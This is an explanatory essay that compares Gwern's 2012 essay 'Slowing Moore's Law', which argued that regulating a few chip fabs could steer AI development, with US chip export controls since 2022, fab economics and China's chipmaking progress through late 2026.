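# Gwern's 2012 essay on slowing Moore's law, compared with chip export controls and compute governance

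## What the 2012 essay argued

*Slowing Moore's Law* is an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, statistics and artificial intelligence, who first posted it in March 2012. Gwern argued that because advanced computer chips come from a small number of very expensive factories, governments could slow the progress of computing by regulating those factories, and so influence which kind of AI arrives first. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. It used export controls, which require a government licence to sell or transfer listed goods, software or services abroad. Researchers also developed a literature on compute governance, which means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power.

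Moore's law is the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, plotted the number of components on an integrated circuit in a 1965 article, and for decades the trend made computing steadily cheaper. The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares chipmaking to printing. Manufacturers project patterns of light onto a thin wafer of silicon while gases in the chamber react with the lit surface, adding material in some steps and etching it away in others. The factories that do this are called fabs, and the cost of a leading-edge fab doubles every three or four years, a trend known as Moore's second law or Rock's law. So even as chips get cheaper, fewer and fewer companies can afford to keep making them.

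Gwern's interest in the subject came from a debate about two possible routes to machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation, also called uploading, means simulating a scanned human brain in detail on a computer. De novo AGI is the essay's term for general artificial intelligence that people build from algorithms, without copying a brain. Gwern granted in a footnote that any real system would probably mix the two. For instance, programmers might model a neural network on brain scans and replace the well-understood parts with simpler code.

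### The chain of claims

The argument has four links:

1. Changes in Moore's law affect what software people can create, AI in particular.
2. The semiconductor industry is, physically, extremely centralised.
3. Its facilities are highly vulnerable to states, though not to small groups such as terrorists.
4. Whoever can act on those facilities can therefore steer Moore's law.

The link between hardware and AI depends on how much computing each route to AI needs. On the view Gwern reported, brain emulation is fairly straightforward engineering, because it means copying the brain in sufficient detail and running the copy, without having to understand how thought works. But it needs an enormous amount of computation, and nobody knew how much. Gwern took a range of estimates from a roadmap to brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. If modelling whole populations of neurons is enough,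 emulation takes about 10^18 operations per second, which supercomputers were projected to reach by 2019. If the random behaviour of single molecules matters, it takes 10^43, which was projected for 2111.

De novo AGI might need as much computing power as brain emulation if it turned out to be equally wasteful. It might also need far less, because programmers may find algorithms that evolution missed or that brains cannot run. Better hardware therefore favours emulation, and mathematical insight favours de novo AGI. Slowing hardware progress would make emulation less likely to come first, while slowing software progress would make it more likely. Slowing both might only delay everything.

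How long regulation could delay brain emulation depends on where in the estimated range its computing requirement falls. The two projected dates imply that supercomputers double in speed about every 13 months (25 powers of ten are about 83 doublings, spread over 92 years). If regulators had halved that pace from 2012 on, the 10^18 machine would have slipped seven years, from 2019 to about 2026, and the 10^43 machine about a century, from 2111 to about 2210.

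Even that assumes that computing power is the bottleneck for emulation. When the essay reached the technology forum Hacker News in October 2013, one reader objected that emulation also needs new imaging techniques to scan a brain. If those techniques are the last piece to arrive, slower chips would not delay emulation. A reader on LessWrong, the forum about rationality and AI where Gwern had first posted the essay, argued that a successful intervention would be more likely to prevent both kinds of AI than to reverse their order, since nobody knew what stood in the way of de novo AGI.

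Gwern described the chip industry as centralised and compared it to a bow tie. Many different skills, tools and materials go in at one side, finished chips go out to every kind of use at the other, and the fabs are the knot in the middle. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's manufacturing, and well-known firms such as AMD and Arm designed chips but owned no factories. A regulator would need to reach only a handful of manufacturers to have an effect, whereas in a network where each node matters little, it would have to reach a large share of them.

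The natural objection is that fabs may cluster only because clustering is slightly cheaper, so a crackdown would scatter production among many small plants. Gwern answered that economies of scale put small plants at a severe disadvantage. Fabs cost billions of dollars each, and manufacturers get better and cheaper as they make more, so small plants would make more expensive chips and development would slow anyway, "exactly as intended". This answer works if small plants really are much less efficient, so the whole argument depends on fab economics.

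Gwern also doubted that chips could be produced in secret. Black markets work for goods that people can make in small, simple workshops, such as most illicit drugs, or that legitimate factories make on the side, such as counterfeit electronics. A fab is very hard to hide because it needs special construction and huge supplies of water and power. All existing fabs also appeared to be in countries allied with the United States.

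Gwern argued that Moore's law had held for more than 60 years because nobody had seriously tried to stop it, not because it was unstoppable. Governments had subsidised chip research since the Cold War, and the main chipmaking countries had seen no major war on their soil in that time. Societies have sometimes given up or suppressed technologies when the political will existed, as when Ming China ended its great ocean voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. A government that wanted to slow computing could target research, without which improvements would soon run out, or production, without which new knowledge would yield only small, expensive batches of chips. The measures he listed escalated from withdrawing subsidies to regulation, then to financial, civil and finally military penalties.

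### What Gwern left unargued

Gwern did not address whether anyone should slow Moore's law. He wrote that recommending it would take a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here". Hacker News readers quoted that sentence in October 2013, so it is not a late disclaimer. As a reason for slowing Moore's law, the essay offers little more than a remark that many people regard brain emulations as untrustworthy and dangerous. Pressed on this in the Hacker News thread, Gwern quoted a paper which said that emulations could be copied freely and run at high speed, might soon outnumber humans and drive wages below subsistence, and in the view of many writers could cause human extinction if nobody controlled them. He added that he cared very little for the "why". By his count, about 100 of the essay's 7,900 words dealt with it, and an Intel shareholder worried about rare disasters could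 have written nearly the same piece.

Gwern acknowledged that slowing Moore's law would do harm. It would probably create a price floor for computing power, which would hurt makers of small embedded processors and buyers in poor countries. Many businesses had also planned on another decade or more of cheaper chips. "Poverty kills," he wrote, "and any delay in economic growth also kills." These losses were fairly certain, but nobody could observe the benefit in advance, because the consequences of either kind of AI become visible only once it exists. When a LessWrong reader pointed out that faster computers also help against other threats to humanity, such as epidemics, Gwern agreed that the policy would affect those too.

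### Why states and not terrorists

Gwern thought a small violent group could not do what a government could, even though so much depends on a few buildings. Fabs are large and stand apart from other buildings, so their owners can guard them against anything short of an army for a tiny fraction of what a fab costs. After a first successful attack, the rest of the industry would pay for whatever protection it had skipped. Transnational groups, such as al-Qaeda in the 2000s, had also fared badly once allied governments set about suppressing them. Local offshoots might delay the industry by some years while it rebuilt elsewhere, but not by decades.

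He also argued that terrorism seldom achieves its stated aims. Terrorist groups change their ideology and refuse compromises, and fewer than 10% of them win. He thought a cause as abstract as delaying AI would do even worse, because success would mean only that chips got no faster, and few people will risk their lives for a cost-benefit calculation.

This rested on an argument about judgement, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If many people separately estimate whether some drastic act would do good, and any one of them can carry it out alone, the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefit. Anyone convinced that AI justifies violence therefore has a reason to doubt their own reasoning. Of the essay's arguments, this one depends least on the technology of the day. New weapons could weaken the claim about guarding sites, though Gwern considered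 that possibility and expected such weapons to favour governments on the whole.

Unlike terrorists, states have armed forces, more or less functioning ways of making decisions, influence abroad, and an interest in the status quo. But Gwern did not expect them to use force. After 1945 the United States alone had the atomic bomb and expected the Soviet Union to build one within five to ten years, yet it rejected proposals for a preventive strike. The case for attacking fabs over a hypothetical AI was weaker in every way. He therefore predicted "with ~100% confidence" that no conventional military attack on fabs would ever be made to delay AGI. An attack on fabs in an ordinary war, such as one over Taiwan, would not refute this prediction, because it covers only attacks meant to delay AGI.

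He doubted that governments would choose the peaceful version either. When a Hacker News reader called it crazy to think that any government would willingly and noticeably harm its own economy to avoid such a risk, Gwern replied "Absolutely" and said that the essay made the same point at length. The essay's thesis therefore describes what a determined government or coalition could do, although Gwern expected none to try.

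### Berglas, and the trouble on LessWrong

Gwern found a precursor to the idea only after writing the essay. In a paper he revised between 2009 and 2012, Anthony Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster computers. He reasoned that banning the software was hopeless because a small team of clever programmers anywhere could take the last step to AI, while making chips requires large investments, many specialities and extremely precise machinery. He therefore wanted governments to deny AI computing power by making it illegal to build the chips, much as they control the fuel for nuclear bombs. Berglas wanted to stop AI of every kind, whereas Gwern asked how to change the order of arrival. According to a survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes, Berglas later gave up the plan and no longer believed that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise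 prevent AGI.

The post drew 89 comments on LessWrong, and some readers took it for an endorsement of sabotage. The early wording invited this reading. The summary concluded that "attacks on chip fabs" could delay brain emulation, and a sentence further down said that "we" might withhold support from hardware development "or actively sabotage it". One reader asked whether that would be illegal, and Gwern answered that it depended on whether the people doing it also made the laws. Another reader left the site over the post. Months later, a third told Gwern that it was still unsettling people who saw the title and summary but didn't read as far as his case against terrorism.

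Gwern rewrote the essay in the autumn of 2012. He gave it a new title, said at the outset that terrorism would not work, reworked the introduction, and deleted the copy on LessWrong so that people would read the current version on his own site. The address of the old post still contains the words "how would you stop moores law", presumably its first title. The summary now refers to "global regulation of chip fabs", and the actor is an organisation such as a world government instead of "we". The conclusion seems not to have changed. Before the rewrite, the essay already had its section on terrorism, and Gwern had defended militarily enforced regulation in the comments. There he also asked how many decades China would need to catch up if the United States, or a world government, cut it off from every foreign supplier.

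### Dating the forecasts

Gwern has kept revising the essay since 2012. He describes his writing as "so incremental" in the *Changelog* of his website, and the version online in June 2026 mixes sentences from 2012 with fab prices from 2017 and supply disruptions from 2018 and 2019. Some of its forecasts may therefore have been written after 2012. The wording of some passages does date them to 2012. The pages on China project forward from "the China of 2012", and the discussion of nuclear weapons puts Hiroshima 67 years in the past. For undated passages, the table gives the nearest evidence of when they were written. Gwern took several of the forecasts from other people and used them as premises.

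| Forecast | When made | When due |
|---|---|---|
| No conventional military attack on fabs will take place in order to delay AGI (about 100% confidence) | Undated sentence in a section from about 2012 | No end date |
| China will almost certainly not join a Western plan to slow chipmaking | 2012 | Open; Gwern looked ahead to about 2040 |
| Chinese processors will match Intel's (a Chinese chip architect's projection) | About 2011 | 2031 |
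| Chipmaking will go on centralising for as long as it can | 2012, in substance | No end date |
| A leading-edge fab may cost more than $100 billion after inflation ("not impossible") | Undated; the paragraph includes figures from 2017 | 2020s or 2030s |
| Rising fab costs may slow or end Moore's law without any intervention | Economic model from 2011 | Between 2015 and 2025 |
| Supercomputers will reach 10^18 operations per second, the low estimate for emulation | Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, before the essay | 2019 |
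| Brain emulation could be feasible | Same roadmap | 2040s |

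## Fab costs and concentration: the forecasts and the record

Gwern expected chipmaking to stay concentrated even under pressure from governments, partly because of Moore's second law, the observation that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years. Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. *Slowing Moore's Law* lists prices for new fabs that rose from $1.5 billion in 1998 to $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. Labour made up less than 10% of costs in the newest American plants, so a company would save little by moving somewhere with low wages. Intel estimated that a company needed about $9 billion in annual revenue to pay for a fab and its machines.

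The advantage of large producers also grows over time. A manufacturer's unit costs fall as its cumulative output rises, a pattern called an experience curve, and Gwern cited a study that found such curves in about 60 areas of manufacturing. Quality can improve as well. Engineers who built an early computer in the 1940s used a cheap, mass-produced vacuum tube, and learned that tubes sold at a premium for their long life were often less reliable. A small new plant's chips would therefore be more expensive and probably worse.

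The number of chip manufacturers had already dropped by 2012. A slide from July of that year, which Gwern must have added after his first version, shows 20 companies making chips at the old 130 nm node and only five at 22/20 nm. In 2026, TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel are the three companies competing to make leading-edge logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory). TSMC is well ahead. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* puts TSMC's 2 nm capacity at roughly 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, against at most about 40,000 for Intel's rival line in Arizona. Gwern's forecast of continuing centralisation has held up, but the survivors were harder to predict. A newspaper article he quoted named Intel, Samsung, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and STMicroelectronics as the only companies rich enough to build new fabs, and left out TSMC.

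Chip production is spreading to new places, but the same companies own the plants. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), TSMC has made 4 nm chips in Phoenix since late 2024 and aims to start volume production of 3 nm chips there in the second half of 2027. Building in the United States is expensive, as Gwern would have predicted. A fab builder quoted by Semiconductor Digest said that construction there costs about twice as much as in Taiwan. The builder also said that an American fab takes 38 months to build, compared with about 20 for one very large Taiwanese plant.

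At least one start-up wants to mass-produce compact fabs. Reyes, a technology writer, describes the company, Fab2, which is led by the chip designer Jim Keller and a former garage chipmaker. The attraction is speed, since a designer could test several versions of a chip in weeks, but this is a long way from competing with TSMC on price.

### What a fab costs in 2026

Chipmaking stayed concentrated even though fabs turned out to cost far less than Moore's second law implies. A fab that cost $5 billion in 2010 would cost $80 billion by 2026 if the price doubled every four years, and about $200 billion if it doubled every three.

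Actual fabs cost far less than that. *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (Downing, 2026) reports that TSMC's application for local tax breaks includes $14 billion for tools and equipment. The industry site SemiWiki lists Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, at $25 billion and two Intel fabs in Arizona at $15 billion each. In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for at least four fabs and some packaging plants in Arizona (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*), which is at most $25 billion per fab. The highest figure is a consultancy's estimate, quoted by Reyes, of $28 billion for a large 2 nm fab.

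At these prices, fab costs have doubled about every seven years since 2010. Before that, the law held up well over the long run. By Quartz's figures, the cost of a fab rose from about $4 million in the early 1970s to $14 billion in 2015, doubling roughly every four years. But the rise had paused before, according to a 2003 article that Gwern quotes. Fabs should have cost $10 billion by then but still cost $2 billion, as they had in the late 1990s, because companies had learned to process more than twice as many wafers an hour in each fab.

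Gwern also wrote that it was "not impossible" for a leading-edge fab to cost more than $100 billion, after inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s. Five billion dollars in 2010 is nearly $8 billion in today's money, so the real price of a fab has only about tripled in 16 years. Gwern's hedged remark covers another 13 years, but if the price keeps rising at that pace, a fab won't cost $100 billion in today's money until some time in the 2040s. Elon Musk has proposed a $119 billion chip complex in Texas, and TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona, but the Arizona money pays for a campus of 12 fabs and packaging plants (Faisal, 2026, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab*).

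Gwern also suspected that companies would stop building fabs at such prices because it would be bad business. His page still reports that Intel halted its Fab 42 in Arizona in January 2014. According to the construction magazine ENR, Fab 42 began operating in 2020, and a year later Intel started building two bigger fabs beside it.

Few companies compete because a leading manufacturer has to build several $25 billion fabs at once and then start again for the next node. James reported that TSMC's capital spending could reach $64 billion in 2026, more than Intel's entire revenue in 2010. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) puts such spending at 30–50% of TSMC's revenue in a typical year, excluding research. A newcomer would have to spend on a similar scale for years before it had a competitive chip to sell. The price of a single fab, which Gwern tracked carefully, understates this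 barrier to entry.

### Lithography, memory and packaging

Most of the money spent on a fab goes on machines, and Gwern overlooked the importance of one kind, the lithography machine, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on a wafer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. For years the best machines used deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm. To print details much smaller than that, manufacturers exposed the same layer two or more times, which takes more machine time and spoils more chips. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so one exposure can replace several.

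Only ASML, of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Nikon and Canon, its rivals in older kinds of lithography, sell none. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines steer it with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. ASML and its specialised suppliers spent decades developing the machines, which cost around $150 million each. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* dates the industry's dependence on ASML to 2020, when TSMC introduced its 5 nm process, the first that required EUV. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, though Stratechery judges that Intel could not have done so economically.

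Gwern's current text never mentions ASML. He lists the price of a lithography machine, $40 million in 2009, as one cost among many, and EUV appears only in a consultant's list of future difficulties. That is understandable for 2012, when nobody was mass-producing chips with EUV. But his method was to look for the chokepoint, which is now further up the supply chain than the fab. A coalition that wanted to prevent new leading-edge fabs would need the Dutch government to refuse ASML permission to ship, and would not have to police every chipmaker. The United States later used this approach against China. It works less well against fabs that already have their machines, although they still rely on ASML for parts and repairs.

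AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which both come from few suppliers. High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit, and TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan. GeekRadar notes that TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, so a processor made in Phoenix may still have to go elsewhere for packaging before it can be used in a server.

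### Floods, fires and power cuts

No government had tried to suppress chipmaking, so Gwern looked at accidents to see what a disruption would do. His main example was the October 2011 flooding in Thailand, which struck an area responsible for about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing. Gwern assumed that the price of storage halves every year, a trend called Kryder's law. He had bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51 in March 2011, so he expected to pay about $50 for three terabytes a year later. The actual price was $200, about four times what he expected. Because prices would take two years to fall that much, Gwern concluded that the floods had set the industry back by two years.

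A reader who wrote as "see" objected that a temporary shortage raises prices without raising the cost of making drives. Research had continued throughout. Once the factories reopened, see had no reason to expect that drives in 2013 would cost more than the old trend implied. Gwern expected no such catching up. He thought prices would fall at the old rate from their new, higher level, and he published forecasts to test this:

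| Gigabytes per dollar | Gwern's forecast | Actual | Forecast using Backblaze's rate before the floods |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 | 24 |
| August 2013 | 40 | 23.3 | 27 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30 | 32 |
| August 2014 | 79 | 33 | 36 |

The reader was too optimistic. In August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes, only slightly more than the 29 it had bought Gwern in March 2011. Gwern's forecasts were also too optimistic, the last one by more than a factor of two, and he concluded that he had underestimated the slowdown.

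A simpler explanation is that drives had not been halving in price every year before the floods either. Gwern quotes the records of Backblaze, an online backup company, whose cost per gigabyte fell by 45% in the two years to January 2011. Annual halving would have meant a fall of 75%. The last column of the table applies Backblaze's slower rate to the price Gwern recorded in August 2012, and the results are within about a sixth of every actual figure. The comparison is rough, because Backblaze buys in bulk and Gwern was looking up the cheapest drive in a shop. Still, it suggests that the floods set buyers back about two years but didn't much change how fast prices fell.

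Costs did fall more slowly later, with Backblaze's dropping by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. By then mergers had left three manufacturers, tablets had taken sales from desktop computers, and the largest drives were no longer cheaper per gigabyte than the 4-terabyte ones, which suggests technical limits. Any of these could explain the slowdown without the floods. Gwern thought mergers were partly to blame, and answered the general complaint about such peculiarities by saying that every industry has them and nobody knows which ones matter until something goes wrong. That is a fair point about forecasting, but it does not show that the floods caused the slowdown.

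The same reader argued that sabotage would have a lasting effect only if it happened often enough to lower the return investors expect from a new fab. This is a good objection to sabotage but a weaker one to Gwern's proposal, because a regulation can lower expected returns for as long as it is in force.

Gwern's evidence from chips themselves is weaker. In July 1993 an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan destroyed the source of most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. Spot prices for memory more than doubled in four weeks. But an analyst he quotes said that a shortage had already begun, the industry identified plenty of substitutes within a week, and other factors explained why the shortage lasted until 1995. Gwern admitted that it was hard to tell how much the explosion had mattered. A supplier with most of the market is a chokepoint only if its customers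 have no alternative, which is true for EUV machines but was not for the resin.

In December 2010 the voltage dropped for 0.07 seconds at a Toshiba flash memory plant. Chips take 8 to 12 weeks to make, so a brief interruption can ruin weeks of work. Gwern wrote that this cut Toshiba's production for the quarter by 20% and the world's by 7.5%, and concluded that "progress is fragile". In the newspaper report he quotes, the 20% is Toshiba's upper estimate for about two months of shipments, and one analyst called it a worst case. A different analyst, who calculated the 7.5%, added that "the impact for the year is nothing." Accidents like these interrupt supply for a few months, but they aren't evidence that chip technology advanced more slowly afterwards.

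### Moore's law slowed anyway

Chips stopped getting cheaper at the old rate, and no regulator was responsible. Stratechery divides TSMC's introductory wafer price by the number of transistors that fit on the wafer. The arithmetic is correct for a 300 mm wafer with no waste, although Stratechery's author is unsure of the exact figures for older nodes. The last row extends the series to 2 nm. It uses a 15% density gain over 3 nm from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* and two conflicting reports of the wafer price: $30,000 from TechNode (2025) and $22,000 to $24,000 from PhoneArena.

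| Node | Year | Million transistors per mm² | Price per wafer | Price per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 3.4 | $1,650 | $6.87 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 16.6 | $2,891 | $2.46 |
| 20 nm | 2014 | 20.9 | $3,677 | $2.49 |
| 16 nm | 2015 | 28.9 | $3,984 | $1.95 |
| 7 nm | 2019 | 91.2 | $9,346 | $1.45 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 138.2 | $16,988 | $1.74 |
| 3 nm (second version) | 2023 | 215.6 | $20,000 | $1.31 |
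| 2 nm | 2025 | about 248 | $22,000–30,000 | $1.26–1.71 |

From 2004 to 2011, the price of a transistor fell fast enough to halve in less than five years. Over the next 12 years it fell by nearly half. At 2 nm it has either stayed about level or risen by 30%, depending on which wafer price is right. Up to 3 nm, manufacturers still doubled the number of transistors per square millimetre about every three years, but wafers cost so much more with each generation that buyers saved less and less.

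The increase at 20 nm occurred because TSMC began to expose layers twice, and the increase at 5 nm because it had to pay for EUV machines. A consultant Gwern quoted in 2012 correctly predicted the 20 nm increase. The 5 nm increase is less certain because it depends on how one measures density. Live in the Future uses a higher density figure for 5 nm and finds that the price fell there, then rose by 22% at 2 nm. Its series also shows prices falling only about half as fast after 2011 as before.

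Gwern had allowed for this possibility. He cited an analyst who expected Moore's law to stop driving mass production from 2014. That was too early, since prices fell again at 16 nm. He also cited a 2011 model by Rupp and Selberherr in which fab costs rise freely until they reach a fixed share of world economic output, then grow only as fast as the world economy. Progress begins to slow in 2015 if that share is 0.01%, and in 2025 if it is 0.03%. A $25 billion fab now costs about 0.02% of world output. The model was roughly right about when progress would slow, but fab costs have grown more slowly than in the model, and the cost of each transistor has mattered more.

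When Moore's law slows without regulation, regulation has less left to achieve, because Gwern measured the possible delay against a trend that would otherwise have continued. Buyers of AI chips have partly avoided the effects of the slowdown because, as Stratechery explains, AI work divides easily among many simple processors running in parallel. A company that cannot wait for cheaper transistors can buy more chips and connect them.

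## US export controls since 2022 and China's chipmaking

American export controls first targeted the chips that work best when connected in large numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the rules on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS gave military and human rights reasons for them, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and AI to monitor its citizens. The aims did not include slowing AI everywhere or changing which kind of AI came first.

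### The rules of October 2022

According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, sellers needed a licence for chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or faster. China could still buy fast chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles. BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement amounted to a ban. A related rule covered parts for any Chinese supercomputer capable of about 10^17 operations a second, a tenth of the lowest estimate for brain emulation in Gwern's essay.

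The equipment limits covered tools for making processors at 16 nm or below, working memory at 18 nm or below, and storage chips with 128 or more layers. If a Chinese fab already made such chips, sellers needed a licence to send it anything covered by American export rules, even old equipment. CSIS notes that the United States had traditionally tried to stay two nodes ahead of China. The new rules were meant to push Chinese chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

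BIS also claimed authority over goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, an advanced chip made in Taiwan falls under American controls if its makers used certain American software or technology, or if a major part of the plant is a product of American technology. Every advanced fab depends on American equipment, so Chinese designers could no longer hire TSMC or anyone else to make high-end AI chips. An earlier version of the rule had forced the chip design business of the Chinese phone and network company Huawei out of the market for several years.

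The remaining restriction applied to US persons, a legal term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They needed a licence to ship or service even wholly foreign equipment if this would help a Chinese fab make advanced chips. BIS expected only five licence applications a year under this restriction, out of about 1,700 for the whole package. But within days, China's leading maker of chip equipment had taken its American employees off product development. Losing toolmakers' engineers can also slow production at a fab that already has its machines.

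### Revisions up to November 2026

Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, soon offered China the A800, which escaped the rule because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS stopped testing connection speed and judged chips by their processing power, both in total and per unit of chip area. Stratechery identifies the A800 and the newer H800 as the main targets. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, BIS also covered more kinds of chipmaking tools and extended the tool controls to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

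The United States could not cut off China's supply of chipmaking tools by itself, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the best ones. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, also restricted some of the company's better deep ultraviolet machines that September. In December 2024 BIS restricted another 24 kinds of tools and high-bandwidth memory, and blacklisted 140 more companies and organisations.

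American chip policy then became less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and in July it said it would allow them again. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, whose processing power is more than three times the 2022 threshold. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include proof that American buyers have enough supply, independent testing in the United States, and safeguards against remote use by others.

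The government relaxed the rules on what China could buy while tightening those on what Chinese companies could use elsewhere. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence wherever it is located. Quartz (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023 and reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had obtained advanced chips.

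Chinese companies could also rent chips in somebody else's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings.

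Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the details may still change.

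### A rival instead of the whole world

Gwern imagined a world government, or something close to one, slowing chip progress for everyone, whereas the United States tried to slow one country while speeding up its own industry. Gwern's first proposed measure was to withdraw subsidies, but Congress approved about $52 billion for American chipmaking and research two months before the October rules. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, restricted who could have them without limiting how fast they improved. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

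Gwern came closest to anticipating the controls in the 2012 discussion of his essay. A reader called "see" argued that countries would never agree to stop improving chips, because any country that refused would gain an advantage, and that if some countries banned better chips, people would smuggle them in from places where they were legal. Even if the main manufacturers did agree, "see" added, China would ignore the danger and go ahead with its own efforts. In response, Gwern asked how many decades those efforts would take without foreign suppliers.

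He based his confidence on the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s many people had expected them to spread to many countries, but by 2012 only eight had them. New nuclear powers had also built fairly crude bombs, since much of the skill in advanced designs comes from practice and cannot be copied from documents. *Slowing Moore's Law* concludes that governments can suppress cutting-edge technology much more easily than decades-old designs. To keep Moore's law going, a country excluded from the industry would have to match the leaders and then keep improving.

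See thought this was a very bad analogy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it served their interests, and they were strong enough to enforce it. An agreement to end Moore's law would hurt every country that signed. This objection is persuasive, and it explains why the American controls were politically possible. Like the treaty, they let the countries that enforce them keep the technology they deny to others. American companies lose sales, but the United States doesn't have to give up better chips.

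### What China has built

In October 2022, CSIS put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, eight years behind Intel, based on when each mass-produced 14 nm chips. That underestimated SMIC, because the analysis firm TechInsights had found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that July. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm SMIC processor. In December 2025, TechInsights identified a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone, but it packed transistors much less densely than TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm processes.

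SMIC was about five years behind TSMC in 2023 and at least five years behind in 2025, measured by when each generation of chips first appeared in phones. It kept advancing despite the controls, but it wasn't catching up. Without EUV, SMIC still depends on repeated exposures, and many of its chips fail. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier.

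Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Some of these chips were not made entirely in China, because TSMC had produced large numbers of processors for a customer that turned out to be supplying Huawei, before stopping in 2024. Chip factories must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show this.

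China is also developing its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype earlier that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. To pay for its wider chipmaking effort, China set up a third national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion.

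China never lost all its foreign suppliers, so these figures can't be used to answer Gwern's question about how many decades it would need. Before the controls arrived, China bought far more chipmaking equipment than it needed at the time, and afterwards it could still buy many older machines. In 2024 more than a third of ASML's sales were to China.

The 2031 forecast in Gwern's essay came from the architect of the Chinese processor Loongson, who expected it to match Intel's processors by then. Gwern used the date only as a hypothetical, to ask what would happen if Chinese fabs were producing mature designs by 2041, about when brain emulation might become possible. In that case, a plan to regulate fabs within reach of American power would be of little use.

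The forecast still has five years left. In November 2023 Loongson introduced a processor that it compared to an entry-level Intel model from 2020. That is a small gap for a company so far behind in 2012, although top Intel models were much faster. Intel has also fallen behind TSMC, so a Chinese company could match Intel in 2031 and still not have the best chips in the world. By then China may reach parity in processors, but probably not in manufacturing unless the EUV project succeeds soon.

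Gwern also thought it very unlikely that China would join a Western plan to restrain chipmaking. He reasoned that its government depended on economic growth, that big chip companies could defend themselves politically, and that Chinese leaders saw international agreements as stacked against them. China also felt entitled to develop as the West had, and he speculated that its people might worry less about robots. The forecast is untested because no Western government has proposed such a plan. China's chip spending since 2022 is consistent with it, but a country under an embargo would probably invest in its own chips whatever it thought of international agreements.

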